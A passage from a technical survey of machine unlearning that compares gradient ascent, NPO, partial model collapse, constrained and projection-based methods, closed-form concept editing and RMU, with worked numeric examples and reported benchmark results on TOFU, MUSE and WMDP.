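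Gradient ascent was also tested on small image classifiers by comparing 100 unlearned models with 100 retrained ones. Most settings either changed almost nothing or broke the model. Alternating ascent with training on the retain set worked for one forget set, but removing 0.2% of the data took about a quarter of the compute needed for retraining.

The argument so far measures success by similarity to a retrained model. *Loss is Not Behavior* (2026) uses the same standard, and its version of the combined objective gives the retrained model only when the weight on ascent is zero. A developer who instead wants the closest model that never gives certain answers does want it to fail on the forget set. But weakening the weight in the example above also makes the model less confident about the 90 retained examples that rely on it, which is worse by either standard.

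### Collapse in language models

Zhang and colleagues tested gradient ascent on TOFU with Llama-2-7B-chat. They measured forgetting with a statistical test of whether the changed model's answers differ from a retrained model's, counting a p-value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. When the model had to forget 1% of the fictional authors in TOFU, the p-value peaked at the sixth step and then fell drastically. For 5% and 10%, it never rose above 0.05. The model's utility quickly fell to zero, its KL divergence from the original model rose steeply even on questions about the real world, and it began writing gibberish.

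A short run on a small forget set doesn't always cause collapse. In *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning*, Pang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) also tried to remove 1% of the TOFU authors from a Llama-2-7B model, and gradient ascent only lowered its utility from 0.62 to 0.60. However, its forgetting score was 0.007, so the model hadn't forgotten much by that test.

Repeated removal requests make the problem worse. In *Avoiding Copyright Infringement via Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024) removed ten books from Llama 3.1 8B one after another. The original model scored 0.66 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge on which guessing scores about 0.25, and 8.2 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation.

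| Method | MMLU after 1 book | After 5 | After 10 | MT-Bench after 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 7.4 |
| Ascent with extra terms | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 4.5 |
| NPO | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 8.0 |

The extra terms trained the model to give unrelated answers about the book and to stay close to the original on other books. They protected the MMLU score, but the conversation score dropped from 8.0 to 4.9 between the fourth and fifth books. With plain ascent, the model's MMLU score ended no better than guessing, but the model could still hold a reasonable conversation. A developer who checked only one of these tests would have missed one of the collapses. Another model, Mistral-7B, scored zero on both tests by the fourth book under plain ascent.

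On the MUSE benchmark, the model lost nearly 100% of its utility under gradient ascent alone, but only 18% when the objective included a term to preserve utility on the retain set. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) cite these figures in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* and note that the damage occurred even though the learning rate was well below those used in ordinary training. The retain term helps, but the combined objective can still be unbounded, and *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* reports that the ascent term tends to dominate the updates.

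A collapsed model can also appear to behave well. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions on forgotten subjects with an added option, "I don't know". Some models trained with ascent-based unlearning chose it often. But they chose it about as often when its text was replaced with "I like the weather in California", and the preference mostly disappeared when the options were shuffled. The models were choosing a position in the list rather than recognising that they lacked the knowledge.

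### Negative Preference Optimization

Zhang and colleagues designed Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) to prevent the collapse. It adapts Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers, one better and one worse, by treating each forgotten answer as the worse half of a pair with no better half. Let $r$ be the changed model's probability for the forgotten answer divided by the original model's. The loss is

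$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb E\big[\ln(1+r^{\beta})\big]$$

where the developer chooses $\beta>0$. Unlike the ascent objective, this loss can't go below zero. Its gradient for each example is the ascent gradient multiplied by a weight:

$$\frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}$$

The weight is 1 at the start, when $r=1$, and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely.

| $r$ | Weight, $\beta=1$ | Weight, $\beta=0.1$ |
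|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.77 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.000002 | 0.40 |
| $10^{-20}$ | practically 0 | 0.02 |

A small $\beta$ makes sense for long answers because $r$ compares the probabilities of whole answers. If each of 20 tokens becomes ten times less likely, $r$ is $10^{-20}$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight approaches 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

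Zhang and colleagues prove that NPO diverges much more slowly than gradient ascent in logistic regression when the forgotten examples barely overlap. The distance from the original parameters grows in proportion to the number of steps under ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. Between step 100 and step 10,000, it grows about a hundredfold under ascent and roughly doubles under NPO. The theorem doesn't cover language models, and even in logistic regression NPO never stops diverging.

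Ten NPO steps with $\beta=1$ take the three-output model to (0.006, 0.796, 0.198), which is 0.27 nats from the original, compared with 0.69 for ascent. But B is now four times as likely as C, so NPO has also squeezed the distribution. When there is only one output to forget, NPO's gradient always points in the same direction as ascent's, so the model follows nearly the same path more slowly. When A has fallen to about 1.6%, B is at 0.73 under NPO and 0.72 under ascent. NPO largely fixes the problem of training that never finishes, but it doesn't determine where A's probability should go. When there are many examples to forget, NPO also has the advantage of concentrating on those the model has not yet unlearned.

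NPO did much better than ascent on TOFU. When forgetting 5% of the authors, only the NPO-based methods got a forgetting score above 0.05. At 10%, NPO with a retain term was the only method to do so while keeping most of the model's utility, and with careful tuning it also did so at 90%. Under NPO, the KL divergence from the original model on the forget set levelled off at a moderate value, whereas under ascent it exploded. Zhang and colleagues conclude that maximising this divergence, as some earlier work did, is a poor objective.

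They were surprised to find that strengthening the retain term also improved forgetting, up to a point. They guess that the retain term preserves the general form of an answer while NPO removes the specific facts. The model then gives fluent but wrong answers, much as a retrained model would.

Other experiments have found several weaknesses in NPO:

- It may remove very little. After Dou and colleagues removed six books from Mistral-7B with NPO, the model's continuations of the sixth book overlapped with the real text as much as the original model's did (0.27 for both).
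- It can still do serious damage. In a test on hazardous knowledge, *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* found that NPO lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's MMLU score from 0.58 to 0.44, even with a retain term.
- It affects unrelated text. Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning*, compared an NPO model with one that had never trained on the forget set. On Wikipedia passages, words that also appeared in the forget set were less likely by 0.12 on average, and some fell from near-certainty to almost zero. A model that should only forget that John Doe is a carpenter may therefore avoid the word "carpenter" elsewhere.
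- It can reveal what it removed. Scholten and colleagues turned 84 forgotten facts into multiple-choice questions. Where the NPO model gave one option a very low probability, that option was often the correct answer.

*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* tries to counter the squeezing by also suppressing the model's own most likely alternatives. One version targets likely tokens, and the other samples complete answers from the model and adds them to the forget set. In the hazardous-knowledge test, the second version kept an MMLU score of 0.54 with slightly better removal than NPO. The method still lowers probabilities without specifying what should replace them, but it blocks the paraphrases that would otherwise gain the most probability.

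### Collapse on purpose

Scholten and colleagues argue that a different kind of collapse is useful. When developers repeatedly train a model on its own outputs, the outputs gradually lose variety, and information disappears with it. This is normally a fault, but their method, Partial Model Collapse, causes it deliberately for the forget questions alone. It repeats three steps:

1. The current model writes several answers to a forget question.
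2. The program selects one at random, favouring answers that share less wording with the model's original answer.
3. The model trains on the selected answer and, at the same time, on the retain set.

The method never trains on the private answer from the forget set, and no part of its objective pushes a probability down without limit. In the three-output example, suppose the model writes two answers each time, and the program always selects B or C over A and picks at random between B and C. A is then selected only if both answers are A, which has probability 0.04. If the model learns to match the selected answers perfectly, its probabilities for A, B and C become (0.04, 0.6, 0.36), and after another round about (0.002, 0.624, 0.374). The odds between B and C stay at 5 to 3, so this idealised version approaches the closest solution.

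In practice some answers score higher than others, and the model gradually gives these more often. Scholten and colleagues prove that, without sampling or approximation errors, the score converges to its maximum and stops varying. The real models ended up producing invented facts, gibberish or generic refusals such as "The answer is not available", although the scoring rule didn't specifically reward refusals. A developer who wants refusals would have to reward them in the score.

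On TOFU's 10% task, with three models of up to 12 billion parameters, this method gave a better trade-off between forgetting and utility than ascent, NPO and four other methods, each with 100 settings. Scores on general tests such as MMLU hardly changed. On the Wikipedia passages, the probabilities of words from the forget set shifted slightly in both directions, with no overall decrease. The method takes somewhat more compute because it generates answers during training. Scholten and colleagues did not test whether further training brings the removed answers back.

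When the answers to the forget questions collapsed, the model's utility beyond those questions also dropped considerably, then quickly recovered. Scholten and colleagues take this as a sign that the final weights may lie in a different region from the original ones, with worse models in between. The changed model may therefore be close to the original in its outputs but not in its weights.

Even a collapse confined entirely to the forget questions adds some deviation there. If the model always gives a refusal that originally had a probability of one in a thousand, it is 6.9 nats from the original on that question. If the original gave the unwanted answer 99% of the time, 4.6 of those nats were unavoidable, and the collapse added the other 2.3.

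## Ways of computing a nearby solution

A formula for the closest distribution doesn't give a network's weights, so developers still have to find weights that produce a distribution close to it. Most methods add a forget loss to a retain loss, limit one loss while lowering the other, or remove the harmful part of each update. For a single linear layer, an exact formula gives the weights.

### A weighted sum of two losses

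The most common objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathcal L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

One approach is to train the model to minimise a weighted sum of a forget loss and a retain loss. The forget loss measures how much of the unwanted behaviour remains, and the retain loss measures how badly the model does on the retain set. Gradient ascent and NPO both take this form when a retain term is added. The approach is popular because it needs only ordinary training and one extra number, the relative weight of the two losses.

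The weight $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between the forget loss and the retain loss. At the best solution with $\lambda=2$, lowering the forget loss by another 0.01 would raise the retain loss by about 0.005. This ratio doesn't measure how much of the behaviour remains at that point or how much utility the model has lost.

For example, suppose a developer minimises the reverse KL from the original model plus 3 times the probability of the unwanted output. The ideal solution divides the odds of that output by $e^3\approx20$. This lowers the output's probability from 20% to 1.2% on one prompt, but only from 99% to 83% on another.

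*Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (Entesari, Hatami and colleagues, 2025) describes another problem with minimising a weighted sum of the retain and forget losses. The original model already does well on the retain set, so its retain loss only needs to stay where it is. The weighted sum rewards lowering it further, which can overfit the model to the retain set and interfere with forgetting. It also rewards lowering the forget loss even after the model has forgotten more than a retrained model would. The weights are especially hard to set when one set is much larger than the other (Mandal and Gottwald, 2025, *UNO*).

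### A limit and a multiplier

Entesari and colleagues replace the sum with a limit on the retain loss:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathcal L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathcal L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)\le\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon=(1+\alpha)\,\mathcal L_{\text{retain}}(\theta^*)$$

Here $\theta^*$ holds the original weights. With $\alpha=0.1$, the retain loss may rise to 10% above its original value.

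This method sets a limit on the loss of utility and removes as much of the behaviour as possible within it, whereas the closest-model principle fixes the removal condition and minimises the deviation. The method suits a company that can't let its product get worse, but the company has to check afterwards whether the behaviour has gone. A developer with a legal duty to remove something needs to fix the removal condition instead. A model can also change a lot while its retain loss stays below the limit, so the retain loss doesn't measure deviation.

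The forget loss flattens the model's predictions on the forget set. It is the squared gap between the largest logit and the average logit, averaged over the tokens of a forgotten answer. With a four-token vocabulary and logits of 5, 1, 1 and 1, the gap is 3, the loss is 9, and the top token has a probability of 95%. If the gap shrinks to 0.3 and the other three logits stay equal, the loss falls to 0.09 and the top probability to 33%. The loss can't fall below zero, which it reaches when all the tokens are equally likely, whereas the loss in gradient ascent can grow without limit. With 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary, a gap of 5 guarantees that no token has a probability above about 0.15%.

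The closest distribution without the behaviour keeps the acceptable answers in their original proportions, and a flat distribution is far from it. Flattening also works only because real vocabularies are large. In the example with three outputs, it would raise the probability of the unwanted output A from 0.2 to 0.33.

The algorithm, called primal-dual because it updates both the model and the multiplier, runs as follows:

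1. Start from the original weights and choose a limit $\varepsilon$ and a starting multiplier $\lambda$.
2. For a few passes through the data, train on the forget loss plus $\lambda$ times the retain loss, keeping $\lambda$ fixed. This is the warm start.
3. After that, take a batch from each set and make one training step on the same sum.
4. Update the multiplier using the retain loss on that batch, then return to step 3:

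$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(\mathcal L_{\text{retain}}-\varepsilon)\big)$$

Suppose the limit on the retain loss is 1.1, the multiplier is 1 and its step size $\eta$ is 0.5. A retain loss of 1.5 raises the multiplier to 1.2, so the next step gives utility more weight. A retain loss of 0.9 would lower the multiplier to 0.9. If the loss stays below the limit for long enough, the multiplier reaches zero and the model trains only on forgetting until the loss exceeds the limit again.

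The algorithm's theoretical guarantee requires convex losses and at least one model strictly within the limit. The original model is always strictly within the limit because $\alpha$ is positive. But the losses are not convex in a neural network's weights, so the guarantee is only approximate in practice.

Entesari and colleagues tested the method on TOFU, removing 10% of its authors. Both scores in the table run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. GradDiff is gradient ascent with a retain term.

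| Model | Utility, Llama 3.2 3B | Forgetting, Llama 3.2 3B | Utility, Llama 3.1 8B | Forgetting, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.660 | 0.083 | 0.628 | 0.013 |
| Retrained | 0.645 | 0.694 | 0.649 | 0.693 |
| GradDiff | 0.529 | 0.583 | 0.626 | 0 |
| NPO | 0.514 | 0.676 | 0.652 | 0.739 |
| RMU | 0.644 | 0.561 | 0.657 | 0.900 |
| Constrained | 0.680 | 0.914 | 0.725 | 0.960 |

The constrained method caused the most forgetting on all four models tested and had the highest utility on three of them. But its forgetting score was well above that of a retrained model, which means it removed too much by that standard. Its answers about the forgotten authors were often incoherent, which lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's fluency score from 9.9 to 7.7 out of 10. The zero for GradDiff is partly a quirk of the measure. The GradDiff model wrote nothing when asked about the forgotten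 authors, and a language model acting as judge gave it 10 out of 10 for forgetting.

On news articles from MUSE, the method removed more from Llama 2 7B than its four competitors did, but the model's score for knowledge of the retained articles fell from 0.555 to 0.397, the lowest of the five. Limiting the loss on retained text therefore doesn't necessarily preserve the model's ability to answer questions about it. On Llama 2 13B, GradDiff did slightly better than the method on both forgetting and retention.

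These experiments are weak evidence that limits work better than weights. Every competing method ran with its weight set to 1, so a better weight might have closed some of the gap. The constrained method also used a different forget loss from the others, so the comparison can't separate the effect of that loss from the effect of the limit. Entesari and colleagues did not test whether further training would bring the forgotten material back.

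### Thresholds or weights

Khalafi and colleagues also use multipliers, but keep the principle's original arrangement by minimising deviation subject to removal. Their method gives each unwanted concept $i$ its own threshold $b_i$ and multiplier $\lambda_i$. In the reverse-KL version, the changed model $p$ must be at least $b_i$ away from the concept's distribution $q_u^i$, and the update is

$$\lambda_i\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda_i-\eta\,(D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_u^i)-b_i)\big)$$

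They estimate this KL by generating pictures with the changed model, comparing the two models' score estimates at every noise level during generation, and taking a weighted sum of the squared differences.

Three arguments favour setting thresholds instead of weights. First, a threshold has a direct meaning, whereas a weight only describes the trade-off at the solution. A weight therefore doesn't set the amount of removal, and doubling it doesn't make a concept twice as important. Second, the right weights can differ greatly between concepts. In the example with two prompts, getting both unwanted outputs down to 1% takes a weight of 3.2 for one and 9.2 for the other. Third, thresholds avoid a search over combinations of weights. Trying five weights for each of ten concepts would mean nearly ten million combinations, whereas the algorithm adjusts all ten multipliers during one training run.

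Khalafi and colleagues accept that, under suitable conditions, setting thresholds and minimising a weighted sum can have the same optimum. Somebody who already knew the weights 3.2 and 9.2 could use a weighted sum and get an equally good model. The advantage of thresholds is therefore that they help find the weights, and the experiments fit this. When the researchers removed three memorised faces from an image model, their method changed the model less than equal weights did for the same amount of removal, because it gave larger weights to the faces that were harder to remove. They did not compare it with weights tuned separately for each face.

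The argument about meaning also depends on the kind of threshold. A limit of "at most 1% of answers" is easy to understand, but few people could say whether a KL divergence of 3 nats from the distribution of horse pictures is large enough.

### Taking the harmful part out of each update

Another approach leaves the objective alone and changes the updates. Let $g_f$ be the gradient of the loss on the forget set and $g_r$ the gradient on the retain set. Gradient surgery subtracts the part of $g_f$ that points along $g_r$ before taking an ascent step:

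$$\bar g_f=g_f-\frac{g_r\cdot g_f}{g_r\cdot g_r}\,g_r$$

The result is at right angles to $g_r$, so a small step along it raises the forget loss without changing the average retain loss, to a first approximation. Mandal and Gottwald found that such steps can still cause collapse unless the developer tunes the step size carefully. They had more success training on the retain set and subtracting from $g_r$ its component along $g_f$. Their full method also adds a training penalty that pushes the two gradients towards a right angle.

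Removing only the average retain gradient from the forget gradient can still damage individual examples. Suppose a model has three weights, the forget gradient is $(1,1,1)$, and two retained examples have gradients $(1,0,0)$ and $(-1,1,0)$. Their average is $(0,0.5,0)$, and removing that direction leaves $(1,0,1)$. A step along it keeps the average retain loss the same but raises the loss on one example as fast as it lowers the loss on the other. Removing both examples' directions leaves $(0,0,1)$, and a step along that changes neither loss.

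OrthoGrad, which Shamsian, Shaar and colleagues (2025), in *Go Beyond Your Means*, designed for small retain sets, therefore uses a separate gradient for each retained example:

1. Compute the average gradient $g_u$ on a batch from the forget set.
2. Compute one gradient for each of the $k$ examples in a batch from the retain set.
3. Replace these $k$ gradients with vectors $q_1,\dots,q_k$ of length 1 that are at right angles to each other and cover the same directions.
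4. Subtract the part of $g_u$ that lies along each of them:

$$g_u^\perp=g_u-\sum_{i=1}^{k}(g_u\cdot q_i)\,q_i$$

5. Step uphill along $g_u^\perp$ and downhill along the average retain gradient, with a weight $\alpha$ to balance the two.

The last step brings back a weighted sum. In speech-recognition tests, this improved results slightly, and training only low-rank adapters instead of all the weights improved them a lot.

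Shamsian and colleagues tested this on Whisper-Tiny, a small speech-recognition model that had to stop transcribing one speaker correctly. The retain set was a tenth of the other training recordings. On separate test recordings, the original model got 11.1% of words wrong, averaged over five choices of speaker. After OrthoGrad it got 14.0% wrong, compared with 32.5% for a method that projects using average gradients and 85.9% for a weighted sum of ascent and descent. Two versions of their own method, both with adapters but without the downhill step, had error rates of 16.4% using separate gradients and 41.2% using the average. The version using the average worked well for some speakers and badly for others.

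A small retain set restricts few of the ways a model's weights can change. Under mild conditions, keeping the loss on one example fixed removes one free direction from the weights. With 86 million weights and 10,000 retained examples, at least 85.99 million directions remain free, and many of them may affect abilities that no retained example covers. OrthoGrad restricts even fewer directions at each step, because it considers only the current batch. It protects those other abilities to the extent that their gradients resemble the ones in the batch.

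The retain set therefore has to resemble the original data. Shamsian and colleagues made a CIFAR-10 classifier unlearn 5,000 random training pictures. Its test accuracy fell from 82.0% to 73.4% when the retain set was 5,000 other training pictures, and to 68.4% when it was pictures of the same kinds of object from another collection. Of the methods tested, OrthoGrad had the best overall score with the substitute pictures, but another method scored higher with the original training pictures.

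A small retain set is still much more useful for projection than for retraining. Using 10,000 pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, OrthoGrad removed the influence of 5,000 other pictures from a classifier, whose accuracy fell from 81.1% to 78.2%. Training from scratch on the same 10,000 pictures gave an accuracy of 3.4%. OrthoGrad's separate gradients take more memory and time than average gradients do. It needed 44 minutes for this task, compared with 18 for projection using average gradients.

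In *Improving Unlearning with Model Updates Probably Aligned with Gradients*, Dine, Furon and Faure (2025) slightly relax the right-angle requirement. They call an update feasible if, to a first approximation, it worsens neither the forgetting objective nor the retain loss. They build such an update by changing only the weights for which the gradients of both objectives have the same sign. If the two gradients are $(2,-1,3)$ and $(1,2,0.5)$, the method lowers the first and third weights and leaves the second unchanged. They prove that such a step, if small enough, never worsens either objective.

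In practice the gradients come from small batches, so their signs are noisy. In one classifier that Dine and colleagues tested, the signs were too uncertain to tell whether the gradients agreed for about half of the weights. Combined with gradient ascent and a retain term, the simple rule reduced test accuracy on pictures of house numbers from 94.8% to 76.0%. Dine and colleagues then multiplied each weight's change by the estimated probability that the true signs agreed, which kept accuracy at 93.4% but made training about 22% slower. They tested only image classifiers.

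All these guarantees hold only for small steps, because they rely on a linear approximation of the loss near the current weights. Suppose a retained output equals $w_1^2+w_2^2$ and the weights are $(1,0)$. Changing $w_2$ doesn't affect the output to first order, so projection allows it. A step of 0.1 in $w_2$ raises the output by 1%, but a step of 1 doubles it. Many small steps can also add up to a large error unless the method corrects for it as it goes.

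*Unified Gradient-Based Machine Unlearning with Remain Geometry Enhancement* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) measures each step by how much it changes the retained outputs, in KL divergence, instead of how far it moves the weights. Doing this exactly would mean scaling down movement in directions where the retain loss curves sharply, which takes too much computation for a large model. The paper's approximation takes a trial forgetting step, trains on the retain set to repair the damage, and uses the repaired weights to choose the real update. It removed a class from a small diffusion model in 50 steps, where earlier methods had needed thousands. Selective Amnesia, Heng and Soh's method, measures the importance of weights only once, at the original model, so its estimates get worse as the model moves away.

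### An exact solution for linear layers

Some layers of a text-to-image model can be edited without any training. A prompt enters the image network as lists of numbers called embeddings. The cross-attention layers, which connect the text to the picture, multiply each embedding $c$ by one matrix to get a key, which determines where in the picture the word applies, and by another to get a value, which determines what the word contributes there. Both products have the form $Wc$.

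Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, edit these matrices using two lists, $E$ for the concepts to erase and $P$ for those to preserve. Each erased concept gets a new target output $v_i^*$, which is the old output for an anchor concept. For instance, an artist's name can get the output for "art". The new matrix minimises

$$\sum_{c_i\in E}\|Wc_i-v_i^*\|^2+\sum_{c_j\in P}\|Wc_j-W_{\text{old}}c_j\|^2$$

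Setting the derivative to zero gives a linear equation, whose solution is

$$W=\Big(\sum_{c_i\in E}v_i^*c_i^{\top}+\sum_{c_j\in P}W_{\text{old}}\,c_jc_j^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_{c_i\in E}c_ic_i^{\top}+\sum_{c_j\in P}c_jc_j^{\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

The edit takes less than a minute. The inverse exists only if the two lists together cover every direction of the embedding space, so the method also preserves each coordinate direction, which amounts to penalising changes to the whole matrix. The successor method in *Empty SPACE* (2026) keeps such a penalty and repeats the calculation to produce a matrix with many zeros.

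A layer with two weights and one output illustrates the formula. Its weights are $(2,1)$. The input to erase is $(1,0)$, whose output must change from 2 to 0, so the first weight must become 0. The only input on the preserve list is $(0.8,0.6)$, whose output is $0.8\times2+0.6\times1=2.2$. Keeping that output with the first weight at 0 requires a second weight of $2.2/0.6\approx3.67$. As a result, the output for $(0,1)$, which is on neither list, rises from 1 to 3.67.

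The smallest possible change to the weights gives $(0,1)$ instead. This leaves the output for the unlisted input unchanged but lowers the output for the listed one from 2.2 to 0.6. Putting both inputs on the preserve list doesn't help, because two weights can't meet all three requirements. The formula then gives a compromise that meets none of them.

| Weights | Erased input (1, 0) | Input (0.8, 0.6) | Input (0, 1) |
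|---|---|---|---|
| Original: (2, 1) | 2 | 2.2 | 1 |
| Preserving (0.8, 0.6): (0, 3.67) | 0 | 2.2 | 3.67 |
| Smallest weight change: (0, 1) | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Preserving both: (0.64, 1.48) | 0.64 | 1.40 | 1.48 |

A preserve list protects only the inputs on it, and protecting one input can damage the output for another. The damage is worse when a preserved input closely resembles the erased one. If the listed input were $(0.99,0.14)$, the second weight would have to rise to about 15, and the output for $(0,1)$ would also rise to about 15.

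Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, which leaves more room, but the same trade-offs appear. Gandikota and colleagues erased the styles of some of 1,000 artists from Stable Diffusion and put all the others on the preserve list. Erasing 100 artists barely affected general picture quality, raising the FID from 14.5 to 15.1. Erasing 500 raised it to 72.4, and the pictures matched their prompts much less well. When they erased only ten artists, they needed about 500 others on the preserve list to leave artists on neither list almost unaffected.

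The method remains in use, partly because it works on any image model whose cross-attention uses linear matrices. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) includes it as a baseline and notes that such methods vary in how well they preserve unrelated features. The erase list has the same limitation as the preserve list, because it identifies a concept by a few short prompts that name it. According to *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models*, prompts that describe the concept without naming it consistently bypass such edits.

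## Removing knowledge and habits from language models

A language model uses one set of weights and one vocabulary for all its answers. If a model has to stop revealing that a certain author was born in Karachi, it still needs the word "Karachi" for questions about Pakistan and the phrase "was born in" for every other biography. The developer therefore has to lower the probability of these words in some contexts without changing it in others. Existing methods differ mainly in how precisely they specify that change.

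### Scrambling activations on hazardous text

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) together with the WMDP questions on hazardous knowledge. RMU works on activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token and passes to the next layer. It makes them useless on hazardous text and tries to hold them fixed on ordinary text:

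1. Keep a frozen copy of the original model and choose a layer $\ell$.
2. Draw a random direction $u$ of length 1, multiply it by a large number $c$, and keep the result fixed throughout training.
3. Run hazardous text through the model. The forget loss is the average squared distance between the activations at layer $\ell$ and $cu$.
4. Run ordinary text through both models. The retain loss is the average squared distance between their activations at layer $\ell$.
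5. Adjust layer $\ell$ and the two layers before it to lower the total:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{hazardous}}\|h_\theta-cu\|^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ordinary}}\|h_\theta-h_{\theta^*}\|^2$$

Here $h_\theta$ stands for the changed model's activations and $h_{\theta^*}$ for the original's. Suppose each activation had two numbers and $cu$ were $(6,8)$. A hazardous token with activation $(1,2)$ would add 61 to the loss. An ordinary token whose activation had moved from $(2,1)$ to $(2.1,1)$ would add 0.01 before weighting, but 12 with $\alpha=1{,}200$, the value Gu and colleagues use. Even small changes on ordinary text can therefore add substantially to the loss.

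The retain loss measures deviation inside the model rather than at its output. Because the layers after $\ell$ stay the same, any text whose activations at $\ell$ are unchanged gets exactly the same output probabilities as before. On hazardous text, RMU uses the same target for every token, regardless of the token's meaning, and does not penalize deviation from the original model.

*On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) explains why the model then writes wrong answers or nonsense. If all hazardous tokens have nearly the same activations, the later layers have only small differences to work with. The logits become close to random, and the model has little confidence in any token. Dang and colleagues also found that training fails to converge when the activations are already longer than $c$, which makes RMU less effective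 in the middle and later layers. Their Adaptive RMU sets $c$ according to the size of the activations and works at most layers.

Li and colleagues used biology papers and cybersecurity documents as the forget set, and kept the WMDP questions for testing. They did not try to remove chemistry knowledge because they were unsure that doing so was worth the loss of general ability. The retain set was Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They had also prepared harmless texts on biology and computing, but RMU worked better with unrelated text, which didn't restore the knowledge being removed.

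The table gives their percentages before and after RMU. Guessing scores 25% on WMDP and MMLU.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 8.30 → 8.17 |

RMU was a large improvement in 2024. On Zephyr, the three competing methods lowered the biology score only to between 43.8% and 59.5%, and they reduced MMLU to between 40.7% and 51.2%. Li and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to read the correct answers from the changed models' activations, which did only slightly better than guessing. They acknowledge that RMU may obscure the knowledge more than remove it, since it changes only three layers.

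RMU is now mostly a baseline for newer methods. The method in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reached lower WMDP scores than RMU on both models tested, with slightly higher MMLU scores. Other methods keep RMU's structure but change the target. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that a random direction disturbs useful and hazardous features alike, so its method moves activations only along features that matter for the forget set. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) finds that the choice of target vector can also bring out other behaviours and abilities, so a random target is not necessarily neutral.

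### A target for every next word

RMU doesn't determine what the model will say in place of the removed knowledge. *Balancing Forget Quality and Model Utility* (Wang, Zi and colleagues, 2025) specifies this by calculating a target probability for every possible next token. In its example from TOFU, the model must forget that the fictitious author Hina Ameen was born in Karachi. A model that has forgotten only this fact should still complete "Hina Ameen was born in" with a city, while one that has forgotten too much may continue with a word that isn't a place.

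Their method uses distillation, which means training one model, the student, to match the output probabilities of another, the teacher. They build the teacher as follows:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the original model further on the forget set, so that it recites the forgotten answers even more confidently.
2. At each position in a forgotten answer, compare the copy's logits with the original's. A logit that has risen marks a token as related to the forget set.
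3. Lower each marked logit in proportion to its rise, and leave the others alone:

$$z_{\text{teacher}}=z_{\text{original}}-\alpha\,\max(0,\;z_{\text{copy}}-z_{\text{original}})$$

Suppose the only possible tokens are Karachi, Lahore and Islamabad, with original logits of 4, 2 and 1. Further training raises Karachi's logit to 6 and leaves the others unchanged. With $\alpha=4$, the teacher's logit for Karachi is $4-4\times2=-4$.

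| Model | Karachi | Lahore | Islamabad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.844 | 0.114 | 0.042 |
| Teacher | 0.002 | 0.730 | 0.268 |

Lahore and Islamabad keep their odds of about 2.7 to 1, so the teacher's distribution is exactly the one closest to the original among those that cap Karachi at 0.002. This works because only one logit rose. In a real model, many logits rise, possibly including those of harmless tokens. Adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a token's logit can rise, and the token can be marked as related to the forget set, without the token becoming more likely.

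The teacher is a poor replacement for the original model. Wang and colleagues report that it does badly on reworded questions and that subtracting logits hurts its answers on other subjects. It also needs two models to run, neither of which has lost the knowledge. Wang and colleagues therefore train the original model, as the student, to match the teacher on the forget set, using reverse KL, which here averages over the student's probabilities.

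The direction of KL matters because training stops before the student matches the teacher perfectly. Consider two imperfect students:

| Student | Karachi | Lahore | Islamabad | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still says Karachi sometimes | 0.100 | 0.658 | 0.242 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| Rarely says Islamabad | 0.002 | 0.970 | 0.028 | 0.21 | 0.40 |

Reverse KL gives the worse score to the student that still outputs Karachi, while forward KL gives it to the student that assigns Islamabad almost no probability. Reverse KL therefore puts more pressure on removing the answer and less on copying the teacher's likely tokens. Wang and colleagues argue that this protects the rest of the model. The teacher's 73% for Lahore is a by-product of rescaling, so there is no reason to teach the student that Hina Ameen was probably born there. Avoiding unnecessary learning should disturb the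 weights that other answers use less.

That protection is for other questions. On the forgotten one, reverse KL is more willing to lose acceptable answers.

On TOFU's 10% task, the method achieved meaningful forgetting even without a retain set. Average accuracy on six general benchmarks fell from 58.3% to 57.3%, while it fell to 55.7% with negative preference optimisation (NPO) and 53.6% with gradient ascent. In Wang and colleagues' tests, reverse KL worked better than forward KL as the forget loss.

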